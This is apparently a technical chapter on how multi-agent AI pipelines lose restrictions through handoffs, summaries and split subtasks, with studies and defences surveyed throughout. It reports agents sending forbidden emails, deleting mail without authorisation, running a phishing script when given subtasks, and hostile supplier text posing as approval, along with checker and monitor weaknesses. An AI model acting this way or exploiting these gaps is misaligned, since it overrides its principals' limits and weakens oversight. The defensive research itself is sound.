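The line "Legal has not approved any contact" in the previous section's example record mentions the approval rule without forbidding the email, as does "legal is reviewing this order" in the first supplier brief. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for restrictions that lose their "operational force" in this way.

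### Mentioned but no longer binding

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Yiheng Sun and colleagues tested how a restriction loses its force between one agent and the next. Each task was an invented office request, such as sharing a document with an outside firm, and a company rule stood in the way because a required approval was missing. Three model calls handled the task:

1. A reviewer read the whole file and identified the obstacle.
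2. A writer turned the review into a handoff message.
3. An executor read the message, the goal and some visible notes, but not the rule or the approval records. It then chose from a short list of actions, some of which the rule forbade.

The reviewer correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 episodes, and the real permissions never changed. Only the handoff varied, so a missed obstacle or a late approval can't explain a forbidden action. Sun and colleagues counted a restriction as weakened if the message reduced it to a caveat, postponed it, omitted it or dropped details needed to act on it.

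| What the handoff did with the restriction | Weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deferred the missing approval to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it within a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
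| Cited an earlier approval or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Compression damaged more messages than deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The two columns can differ because the first measures damage to the message and the second measures what one executor did with it. Compression mostly deletes content. It weakened or removed the name of the responsible authority in 88.9% of messages but the safe alternative in only 54.2%, so many executors still had a harmless option. Deferral can give the executor a reason to take the forbidden action. In one example, an old note came to look like an authorisation, and the duty to check for approval was no longer assigned to anyone in particular.

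This doesn't make compression the safer of the two. In a separate test, compression over three or four simulated handoffs, with added pressure to deliver, led to forbidden actions in about 80% of episodes. A light summary in the same test weakened a quarter of the restrictions but led to no forbidden actions, so a builder who tested only the final action would have missed the weakening.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary handoffs go wrong, because the researchers prompted the writer to produce each kind of distortion and simulated the whole chain of compressed handoffs with a single model call. They also told the executor to treat the message as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which made forbidden actions more likely once a restriction had become a caveat. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 mini chose no forbidden action in 216 episodes, while DeepSeek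 V4 Pro with reasoning on chose one in 58.3% of its episodes.

### The four fields a restriction needs

Sun and colleagues describe a restriction with four fields: whether the agent must stop, which condition remains unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do instead. They tested these fields by giving each of 64 handoff messages, nearly all damaged, to two executor setups, for 128 runs per version.

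| Version | Executor recognised the restriction | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Message left as it was | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All restored except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All restored except one of the other three | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |
| Message left as it was, executor told to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The stop status did the most work. In a related test with freshly written messages, restoring it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Restoring only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%, which is why "Legal has not approved any contact" is too weak by itself. (Some repairs also replaced the action that the message recommended, so the added wording doesn't deserve all the credit.)

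The authorisation check worked almost as well as repairing the record in correcting the executor's behaviour, but 95.3% of the messages were still damaged. Another agent that later reads the same message without the check works from the same faulty account. Even an executor that knows approval is missing may not know whom to ask for it. A builder should use both, since a repaired record helps every later reader and the check catches any record that was not repaired.

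Every task in these tests had an unmet condition, so an executor that never did anything would have scored perfectly. A builder should also test cases in which Legal *has* approved, to see whether the pipeline then sends the email.

In the supplier example, a bad handoff might read:

> Contact Harrow about 20,000 cartons by noon. Legal sign-off is in progress, so confirm it where appropriate. Legal cleared a similar order in March.

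Every sentence in it could be true. But the deadline comes before the rule, the duty to confirm has become optional, and the approval from March looks as though it might cover this order. A good handoff would carry the restriction as a separate record:

- **Stop:** Do not send anything to any supplier about this order.
- **Unmet condition:** Legal must approve contact for this order. The approval box is empty.
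- **Who can resolve it:** The legal department. The employee, the manager and other agents cannot.
- **Permitted meanwhile:** Draft the email, send Legal an approval request and wait.

The words "for this order" rule out the March approval. The last field gives an agent trying to finish its job something useful to do. The record contains neither the salary nor the manager's memo, so every stage can receive it in full. Later stages should copy it word for word. Only the approval system should update the record when Legal approves, because if any agent could change it, a mistaken "Legal is happy with this" would lift the restriction.

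### What summaries drop

A long-running agent can also lose restrictions without any handover to another agent. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace its older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a user message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the restriction in 28 of those 30.

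Repeating the restriction after compaction cut the number to 13, which is still a lot for such a plain instruction. One likely reason is that a summary can also change the task. In the session Wang and colleagues describe, a request for suggestions had become a task to delete promotional mail and spam. A builder who restores a lost restriction should therefore also check that the task description still matches the original request.

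Estimates of how much compaction drops vary widely. Across Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that 81% of users' instructions survived in 44 real sessions. The second figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues planted many of their restrictions in conversations assembled from unrelated ones. But even in the real sessions, compaction dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. An agent can often recover a lost product feature from its half-finished work, but it can't recover a rule against sending an email from the draft.

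The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break those rules. Across seven models, violations rose from zero to 30% after the agents' context was compacted into a summary once. Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs, and agents working from DeepSeek's did so in 33% to 93%. GLM-5.1 itself broke them in 53% of runs when it worked from a DeepSeek summary.

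When Chen kept the rule outside the summary and added it back after each compaction, violations returned to zero. This took about 47 tokens. Violations also didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which many harnesses don't compact. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones would lose fewer rules, but adding the rule back takes so few tokens that it is worth doing anyway.

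### From "may" to "is"

Rewriting can also change how certain a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. One rewrite turned chronic lung disease from a possible explanation for something on an X-ray into the explanation. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of rewrites changed the certainty of the original. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

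Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. An instruction to preserve certainty, added to two others about accuracy, made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the rewritten scientific findings still differed from the original in certainty. These figures depend on another model's judgment of which text sounds more certain, and people often disagree about that. The problem was much smaller in whole medical reports, where it affected 2% to 5% of statements.

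Strong statements can also become weaker. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners through chains of 100 relays, all with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The versions ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, scoring from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point assertiveness scale. By the end, all ten scored close to 4.4.

Neither study tested rules, but both kinds of change would be dangerous in the supplier case. "Legal may approve this on Friday" could become "Legal is approving this on Friday", and "must not contact any supplier" could become "should avoid contacting suppliers". Either change would make sending the email look more acceptable. A stop status that can only be "stop" or "go" can't be gradually strengthened or weakened in this way.

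A summary can also keep a claim but drop its source. If Harrow writes "your legal team has approved this", a summary may store "Legal has approved this", which looks like a statement from Legal. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in 49 combinations of a model and a method for writing an agent's long-term memory, and found it in 48. On average, the memory gave a claim more authority than its source allowed in 17.8% of cases. The systems stored only 26.0% of the claims, so about two thirds of the stored claims had this error.

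Zhan and colleagues then added a label to each memory showing what its source could authorise. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. In the supplier record, such a label would let the final agent tell Legal's approval apart from Harrow's claim about it.

### Permissions that can only narrow

The final agent can misread or ignore even a perfect written record of the restrictions. Software that blocks forbidden tool calls, as CaMeL's policy checks do, keeps its own list of permissions, so a restriction still applies if a summary weakens its wording.

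In a pipeline, permissions also have to survive delegation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources on agent permissions and conclude that delegated authority should only shrink as it passes down a chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives this an exact form. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not take in one session. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to a role with scope S₂, the new agent receives

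S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent may do only what both scopes allow, and it inherits every prohibition in either one. Software outside the model calculates the combined scope, so no agent can regain a permission by claiming to have it.

This rule can leave the final agent in a staged pipeline without a permission it needs. Suppose a controlling program may read, draft and send. The editing stage's role allows reading and drafting, and the final agent's role allows drafting and sending. If the editing stage starts the final agent, the final agent may only draft, because the editing stage can't pass on a permission it doesn't have. Giving the editing stage permission to send would fix this, but it would also let a stage that reads untrusted text send emails. A better design has the controlling program start each stage itself, so that the final agent receives its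 permissions from the program and the editing stage passes on only the brief.

Legal's approval must also work without widening anyone's scope. In Muruaga's system, even a final agent with permission to send needs an approval token for actions with a high impact score. The token works once, in one session, for one action with its exact contents, so it no longer matches if the agent changes the email after Legal approves it. The impact score combines how irreversible the action is, how far its effects reach and how sensitive the data is. A short email asking about cartons would probably score low, so the company would have to set the system to require a token for every supplier email.

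Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as though the model had already been compromised. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the setting, and in none with it. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system also lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions that needed a token.

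### What each approach leaves uncovered

Software can enforce only the rules it has been given. On InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests, Muruaga's system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after he removed one forbidden combination from the list. Among attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because the agent was allowed to take that action. The system doesn't evaluate the details of each call, and it doesn't carry forbidden combinations over to a new session.

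Many written rules have no matching built-in software control. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strict the comparison was. A control can block a particular command, for example, but none can recognise every secret that might end up in a saved file. Extra code could cover more of the rules, but sometimes the software lacks the facts it needs. If a lawyer approves the carton order by phone and nobody records it, the email gateway cannot check for that approval.

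Written rules can cover such cases, but agents may apply them too loosely or too strictly. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file. One, Codex CLI, followed a general rule in the file that conflicted with its tasks, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three followed the task instead, and their scores fell little. Dhuri also put a software gate in front of some forbidden services. Agents tried to use these services in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. Attempts were too rare to show whether the rules file discouraged them, but the gate didn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

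For the supplier rule, the gateway should refuse any supplier email sent without a valid token, and the four-field record should explain the refusal so that the final agent asks Legal instead of looking for another route, such as the supplier's web form. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends storing approvals outside the model's context, along with a count of how often the agent has used each one. Otherwise, an agent that restarts after a crash might use the same approval twice.

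The pipeline should also compare the record before and after each handoff. Shah and Kathrotia tested such checks on 120 runs with planted faults and 120 without. Ordinary code caught 91.7% of the faults and raised no false alarms. It missed restrictions that paraphrasing had weakened, since a text comparison can find a missing approval number but not a weaker wording. Adding a model to compare the meaning raised the detection rate to 98.3%. The text comparison is enough for a record that every stage should copy word for word, because any change is an error.

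Some restrictions will have to remain in prose. A permission to send email can't enforce "Do not promise Harrow any future orders", because that restriction depends on what the email means. Similarly, if Legal approves contact with both suppliers, no permission in the system would stop the final agent from favouring the one that the manager's friend owns.

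## When the final agent cannot see what its work is for

Rules and permissions cover only the harms that somebody foresaw. For other harms, a pipeline depends on the final agent to recognise a harmful task and refuse it, as developers train models to do. But a pipeline that hides a task's purpose also hides much of the information the agent would need to recognise the harm.

Suppose the editing stage in the supplier case mixes up two files and tells the final agent to "attach file 7 to draft 3 and send it". File 7 is the personnel page, and draft 3 is addressed to Harrow. An agent that knew the whole task would probably notice that nobody needs a salary to quote for cartons. An agent that has only the instruction must judge by how such instructions usually turn out. If s is the step and g is the job it belongs to, the chance of harm is

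P(harm | s) = Σ P(g | s) · P(harm | s, g),

where the sum runs over all the jobs that might include this step. If one such instruction in 500 leads to harm, an agent that refused them all would be wrong 499 times. Sending the file is the sensible choice given what the agent knows, and a stronger model with the same instruction would probably send it too. An agent that knows g can use the one term that applies in place of the average.

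### Subtasks that hide the warning signs

In many systems, an orchestrator splits a task and gives the parts to workers. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested such systems on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks on copies of real websites. One system, Magentic, gives its web-browsing worker single actions such as "click button". No agent refused or raised a warning in 66% of Magentic's runs, compared with 30% for LangGraph, whose workers receive larger subtasks with the full context.

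Arora and colleagues' figures only weakly support their view that the tiny instructions are partly to blame. Most of the difference between the two systems comes from their planners, since LangGraph's stopped 52% of the tasks and Magentic's only 3%. In both systems, the workers stopped about a third of the tasks that got past the planner. Splitting the work also wasn't always less safe than using a single agent. Magentic completed 33.6% of the harmful SafeArena tasks, compared with 46.0% for one agent, but on a set of risky coding tasks it completed 83.7%, compared with 62.5%.

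Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of subtasks more directly in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (April 2026). They wrote 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The user's instruction was always benign, but there was danger either in the setting, such as a phishing email, or in the outcome, such as forwarding a document that contained passwords. They ran each task three times and counted the task as a failure if the agent did the harmful thing in any run.

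Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% as the operator in CoAct-1, a system in which GPT-5 splits the task and Sonnet clicks and types. The two rates aren't entirely comparable, because Sonnet had 15 steps per task when it worked alone and CoAct-1 had up to 25, which gave it more time to finish something harmful.

The timing of the refusals helps to explain the result. When Sonnet or the more cautious Claude 4.5 Opus refused a task, it almost always did so at the very first step. Once it had started work, it rarely stopped, even with harmful content on the screen. In CoAct-1, the orchestrator reads the user's request first and made nearly all of the refusals. Sonnet started from a subtask, which it hardly ever refused.

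Ding and colleagues then picked 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused by itself but CoAct-1 had never refused. They joined the orchestrator's subtasks into one list and gave it to Sonnet, working alone, in place of the user's instruction.

| What Sonnet received | Tasks with a harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| The orchestrator's full list of subtasks | 79.1% |
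| An instruction that Sonnet reconstructed from the list | 86.1% |

The first figure is above zero because Sonnet refused less consistently when the tasks were rerun. Choosing tasks on which the two systems disagreed also makes the gap larger than on ordinary tasks. But the same model did the work in every row, so the change of instruction must have mattered. In one task, Sonnet recognised an email as phishing and declined to touch its attachment, but when given the subtasks, it downloaded the attached script and ran it.

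For the last row, Sonnet saw the first screenshot and the subtasks, and had to infer what the user wanted. Doing so did not restore any of the lost caution. A builder therefore can't make up for a missing purpose by telling the final agent to infer it.

Larger subtasks helped somewhat, but only at the orchestrator. On 80 tasks that had ended badly at least once before, Ding and colleagues let the operator take 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps per subtask, and the orchestrator refused 5, 5, 7 and 15 tasks. To hand over a whole task at once, the orchestrator had to write out the full plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, which made the risk easier to recognise. The operator refused only one or two tasks at each subtask size.

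Even an agent that has the full instruction and can clearly see the danger sometimes carries out the task. Opus, working alone, read out an abusive message word for word and then forwarded it as asked. It also identified a website as a gambling site and then wrote a strategy guide for it.

### Repeating the request before the final answer

A model can lose track of a request that is still in its context. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (October 2026), Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues gave 11 models about 7,900 harmful requests, each with a picture. On average, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of the time without tools and 38.0% of the time with tools for such things as zooming in or reading text in the image. The failure rate also rose for newer models, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

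The researchers then tried a reminder. Whenever a model had answered after using a tool, they discarded its answer, showed it the original question and picture again, and asked it to answer without tools. The reminder didn't mention safety, but it reduced refusal failures by "7.6%". The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative change.

A relative change is much more likely. A drop of 7.6 points would take the average from 38.0% to 30.4%, which is lower than the rate without tools, yet the paper describes the reminder as only a partial remedy. A relative drop gives

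38.0 × (1 − 0.076) ≈ 35.1,

a fall of 2.9 points, or about half of the harm that the tools had done. The paper also gives its other relative changes with a percent sign and its absolute ones without.

The reminder gave each model a second attempt as well as a second look at the request, and Takehi and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two. All the requests were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reminder also makes models refuse harmless ones more often.

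In a strict pipeline, the final agent has never seen the request. Re-grounding the agent would supply this missing information, as it did for the mathematics problems. The table from Ding and colleagues suggests that the safety benefit could be much larger than 2.9 points.

### Passing on a short statement of purpose

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the handoff message, a few dozen tokens long, explaining what the step is for. If the instruction to send file 7 had ended with "so that Harrow can quote for 20,000 cartons", the final agent would have had a reason to check why a personnel page was attached. Ding and colleagues compared whole instructions with subtasks and did not test a short line like this, so how much it would help is unknown.

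The line stating the purpose should be in the user's own words where possible, because a stage that rewrites the purpose can make it sound more innocent. The line should also come from a stage that has not read any outside text. Otherwise Harrow could write "Legal needs this file sent today" in its email, and the pipeline could present that as the purpose.

Sometimes the purpose itself must be kept secret. If the company needs the cartons because it is about to close a warehouse, the final agent can do its job knowing only that they are "for delivery by 1 March". This keeps the plan secret, but it also means the agent cannot notice anything wrong with it.

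### Following sensitive content through every stage

People can also split a harmful task on purpose so that each agent's share of it looks acceptable. *SafeFlow*, a defence by Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in the paper *SafeFlow*, covers accidental and deliberate splits alike because it doesn't need any single agent to recognise the purpose. It works like this:

1. **Labelling.** Word patterns, tool descriptions and a language model label the request for risks. The seven labels include reading sensitive material, using credentials and sending something outside.
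2. **Tracking.** Each handoff copies the labels forward, even when a stage rewrites or summarises the content. Tools add labels of their own.
3. **Holding.** Harmless or reversible steps run at once. Steps such as an external email or a deletion wait.
4. **Checking the whole path.** Fixed rules compare where the content came from with where it is going. A held action goes ahead only if the task needs it, the target is authorised and no rule forbids the path.

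In the supplier case, the personnel page would get a "sensitive" label when the intake stage read it. The label would remain after the page became "file 7", so SafeFlow would block the email to Harrow. Language models supply the labels and summarise the evidence, but they can't remove a label or approve an action.

On 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The best of three rival defences cut it to 27.5%, although the rivals checked only the prompt and the next action. SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful task. Completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95.0% to 90.6%, and the share of them wrongly blocked rose from about 1.4% to 5.9%.

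One test varied only how much evidence SafeFlow's reconstruction step could use. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time when it could use only local evidence and 12.4% of the time when it could use everything upstream. Dai and colleagues also tried attacks designed to hide the labels or disguise the tools, and these succeeded 22.7% of the time on average.

Like the permissions in the previous section, SafeFlow can't catch the manager's favour to Harrow, because an email to an approved supplier doesn't follow a forbidden path.

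### Logs that link an action to its instruction

When something goes wrong, an investigator has to find out which instruction the agent was following when it took an action, and ordinary logs often don't show this. Suppose the same agent is handling the carton order and a pay review for the personnel department at the same time, and the log shows that it opened the salary page. This was proper only if the agent did it for the pay review.

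Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if no field in a log records the instruction behind each action, nobody can determine from the log which instruction each action served. With two instructions and n logged actions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the actions to the instructions, and all of them fit the log. The result is true almost by definition, but it does rule out recovering the assignment later through clever analysis. In a simulation with parallel subtasks, grouping actions by the identifiers from ordinary tracing software recovered a median of only 6% of the actions that belonged to an instruction.

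The proposed remedy is a gateway between the agents and their tools. It stamps each action with an identifier for the instruction that authorised it. When one agent passes work to another, the new identifier points back to the old one, so an investigator can trace an email, for example, back to the request that started it. In a small deployment, this added 247 bytes to a 341-byte record and took less than 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls.

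The gateway doesn't store the content of messages, so the log doesn't hold another copy of the salary. Without that content, the log can't show whether an action was what the user wanted. If a hostile line in Harrow's email makes the agent forward a file, the log records this under the employee's carton order. Actions that bypass the gateway leave no record.

### A checker with a wider view and no tools

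Showing the final agent less information helps protect privacy and shield the agent from hostile text, but it also makes it harder for the agent to judge whether its work could cause harm. A builder who gives one agent both the full file and the mailbox improves that judgment but gives up both protections.

A separate checker eases this conflict. It can read the request, the plan and the sensitive records, but it has no tools and can only allow or block what the final agent proposes. Hostile text might trick it into a wrong verdict but can't make it send anything. The secrets it reads stay out of the email because another agent writes it. The checker should answer only yes or no, like the inspector that reviews drafts.

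Anthropic uses a checker of this kind in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews risky actions before they run and checks each task the main agent hands to a subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks as though the user had asked for it. At the handoff, the checker can still compare the task with what the user wrote and block it. When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews its actions again but can only attach a warning to the result.

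This checker is deliberately limited to reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read tool results, where hostile text usually arrives, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added both, the checker did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the checker caught more of these actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it no longer knew the purpose of the work.

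The checker can't verify some facts because its view is limited. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission when it didn't cover the action. The statement "Legal cleared a similar order in March" could cause the same mistake in the supplier case.

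People also do this job badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the checker caught 89%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better, but real users approve 97% of such requests.

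Anthropic later improved the checker after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This is a promising way to give a checker more context, because software can supply such facts without passing on text that a stranger wrote. For the email with file 7, the checker would need three facts: the file is a personnel record, the address belongs to an outside firm, and Legal's approval box is empty. It could then block the email without reading the salary or Harrow's message.

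SafeFlow is riskier here because its models do read retrieved text. When Dai and colleagues planted hostile lines in that text, the success rate of attacks rose from 12.7% to between 14.1% and 15.4%. The increase was modest, partly because fixed rules make the final decision.

Even a good checker leaves several problems. Like any filter that reads the full file, it exposes the private details to whoever runs its model. An attacker who can't get an action approved may still get a legitimate one blocked, for example to delay an order from a rival. A steady preference for Harrow doesn't show in any single action, so the checker, like the overseer in the Lumen example, would need the manager's memo and a rule against such favours. An operator who wants biased advice, like the one in Li's hidden-objective experiment, is unlikely to supply either. The checker therefore protects users from the operator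 only if somebody else decides what it sees and what it must block.

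## Testing which stage changed the outcome

A company that finds its pipeline favouring Harrow has to know which stage is responsible before it can fix the problem. The emails show the preference but not its cause, which could be a line in the intake stage's summary, the editing stage's wording or an instruction in the final agent's prompt. A test that can tell these apart has six steps:

1. **Log every message.** Save the exact text that each stage receives and returns, with its prompt and the model's name.
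2. **Check what each stage received.** Use the logs to confirm that nothing reached a stage that was supposed to work without it.
3. **Run the whole pipeline.** Test the assembled system as well as its parts.
4. **Reverse the hidden target.** Repeat each task with Delmar as the favoured supplier and everything else unchanged.
5. **Change one component at a time.** Remove or replace a single prompt, message or stage, and compare the results.
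6. **Score blind.** Hide from the scorer which version and which target produced each result.

This order saves work because comparing versions of a pipeline is pointless if the final agent gets the manager's memo from a stray file in every version.

### What the logs can settle

Li's paper on hidden objectives opens with a case in which a user had to choose between two device-protection plans, Aster and Boreal, and the private objective favoured Aster. The direct reply leaned towards Boreal, while the three-stage pipeline recommended Aster. Li kept the replies but not the messages between the stages, so nobody can now investigate which stage changed the outcome, and Li can only sketch what the Id and the Censor might have passed on.

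In the main experiment, Li saved every stage's output. In one record, the target was a language course called K. The Id proposed to play down K's smaller number of live sessions and to end with an unqualified recommendation. The Censor listed both methods as removed, but its rewritten objective still began "Strongly and decisively recommend Course K". The Censor therefore passed on both the recommendation and much of its force. The same record has a mood of "urgency", which probably came from the objective, since nothing in the user's question was urgent.

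A tester can check what a stage received by planting a distinctive false detail in each private item, such as a salary of €48,317, and searching the logged inputs for it. This simple check finds copied text but misses paraphrases and hints. To look for hints, the tester can show people the user's question and one stage's input, and ask them which of two options the operator favours. If the input contains no hints, about half the guesses should be right.

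Li's moods would suit this test. A tester could take one mood from each of the 50 combinations of a decision and a target. Someone guessing at random would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence of a leak.

### Whole runs with the target reversed

In Li's experiment, the individual stages looked safer than the full pipeline. The steering appeared only when Li ran the full pipeline and reversed the target.

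Reversal cancels a fixed preference for one product, and also a habit of choosing the first option on the list, as long as the list stays in the same order. Li varied the layout between decisions anyway, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single layout. Li also alternated which path ran first, a sensible precaution with a hosted model because the provider can change the model without changing its name.

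A test also needs a case in which steering should be easy to detect. Li wrote a second version of each decision in which the two options were identical in every way that mattered to the user. If a hidden target doesn't change the advice even in these cases, the test is probably too weak to detect steering anywhere else.

The same method works for other secrets. A tester can change the salary in the supplier file from €48,000 to €84,000 and compare the emails to Harrow. If the emails differ consistently between the two salaries, information about the salary is getting through, even if no email mentions it. The tester needs several emails for each salary, since a model's wording can vary from run to run.

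### Six versions of one pipeline

Li's two paths differed in their prompts, the number of model calls, the mood and the wording of the goal, so Li attributes the gap only to the complete paths and lists the controls that could separate the causes. An invented follow-up could use six versions, or arms:

| Arm | What the final model receives | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Raw objective, one call | The full manipulative objective | −0.15 |
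| B. Direction only, one call | "Favour Lumen", with no tactics | 0.17 |
| C. Raw objective, three calls | The full objective and two earlier drafts of the reply | −0.12 |
| D. Full pipeline | The mood and the rewritten intention | 0.20 |
| E. Pipeline without mood | The rewritten intention | 0.18 |
| F. Pipeline with the target removed | The mood and an intention that names no favourite | 0.03 |

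The scores are net target alignment, on which zero means no net steering. With Li's 25 decisions, two targets and five repetitions, the test needs

25 × 2 × 6 × 5 = 1,500 replies.

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question | Invented difference |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | Does the manipulative wording push the model away from the target? | 0.32 |
| C − A | Do extra calls change the advice? | 0.03 |
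| D − B | Does the pipeline steer more than a plain request? | 0.03 |
| D − E | Does the mood matter? | 0.02 |
| D − F | Does the steering depend on naming the target in the intention? | 0.17 |

These invented results would suggest that the manipulative wording explains most of Li's gap, and that one polite sentence steers the model nearly as well as the pipeline. If arm B had scored −0.14 instead, the model's answers would be shifting away from a private preference even when the wording was mild. The three stages would then have an effect that a plain request could not, which would be a stronger reason to worry about pipelines.

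Arm F should score close to zero if the intention is the only route for the target. A score reliably above zero would suggest another route, most likely the mood. The tester should also read the Censor's output in this arm, because telling a model to remove the target doesn't guarantee that it will.

Some comparisons isolate a single change better than others. Arms B and D also differ in the number of calls, the mood, and the final prompt, which presents the preference as a private objective in one arm and as the model's own guiding intention in the other. A seventh arm could use the pipeline's final prompt with a handwritten intention and no earlier calls, which would require 250 more replies. Arm E should reuse the intentions saved from arm D, because running the earlier stages again could produce slightly different intentions, and the comparison would no longer measure the effect of mood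 alone.

Editing a prompt can easily introduce unintended changes, so when Bu and colleagues varied the instructions around a single handoff, they automatically checked that every other stage's prompt stayed identical, character for character.

Small differences would remain uncertain. The interval around Li's gap extends almost 0.1 on each side. If the new arms vary as much, a measured difference of 0.02 between D and E would not rule out a mood effect of 0.1. Halving the interval would take about 100 decisions. With five comparisons, there is up to a 25% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level even if none of the changes matters. The tester should therefore name the main comparison before the test and apply a stricter standard to the rest.

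### How a scoring rule can inflate an effect

Li first tried a simple scoring program, which generally took the first option named in a reply as its recommendation. Reading whole replies gave a much smaller gap:

| Scoring rule | Direct path | Mediated path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option named | −0.116 | 0.844 | 0.960 |
| Whole reply | −0.156 | 0.196 | 0.352 |

The program miscounted replies that named one option first and then recommended each option for different circumstances, such as "Lumen. Choose it if you want to speak sooner, but take Verba if your week is unpredictable." The questions may have encouraged such replies, because in the one Li prints in full, the user asks for the option's name first.

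The program's score was too high by 0.040 on the direct path and by 0.648 on the mediated path, so the errors did not cancel out in the gap between the two. A builder should check an automatic scorer separately on each version of the pipeline, because a good average over all the replies can hide a large error on one version.

It would still be reasonable to report the program's count as a measure of prominence, alongside the count of actual recommendations. At least 84% of the mediated replies opened with the target, and a hurried reader might not read past the first word.

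Reading the whole reply also involves judgment. Two separate coding passes labelled every reply, and a third settled the disagreements. Li reports how well the first two agreed using *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the mediated path of the main test, the coders agreed on 86.0% of replies and kappa was 0.745. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 45%:

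(0.860 − 0.451) / (1 − 0.451) ≈ 0.745.

On the direct path, the coders agreed on 92.0% of replies, with a kappa of 0.865. When the options were identical, they agreed on 99.2% of the mediated replies, so the pipeline's replies weren't generally hard to classify. The difficulty came from conditional advice about real trade-offs, which the main result depends on.

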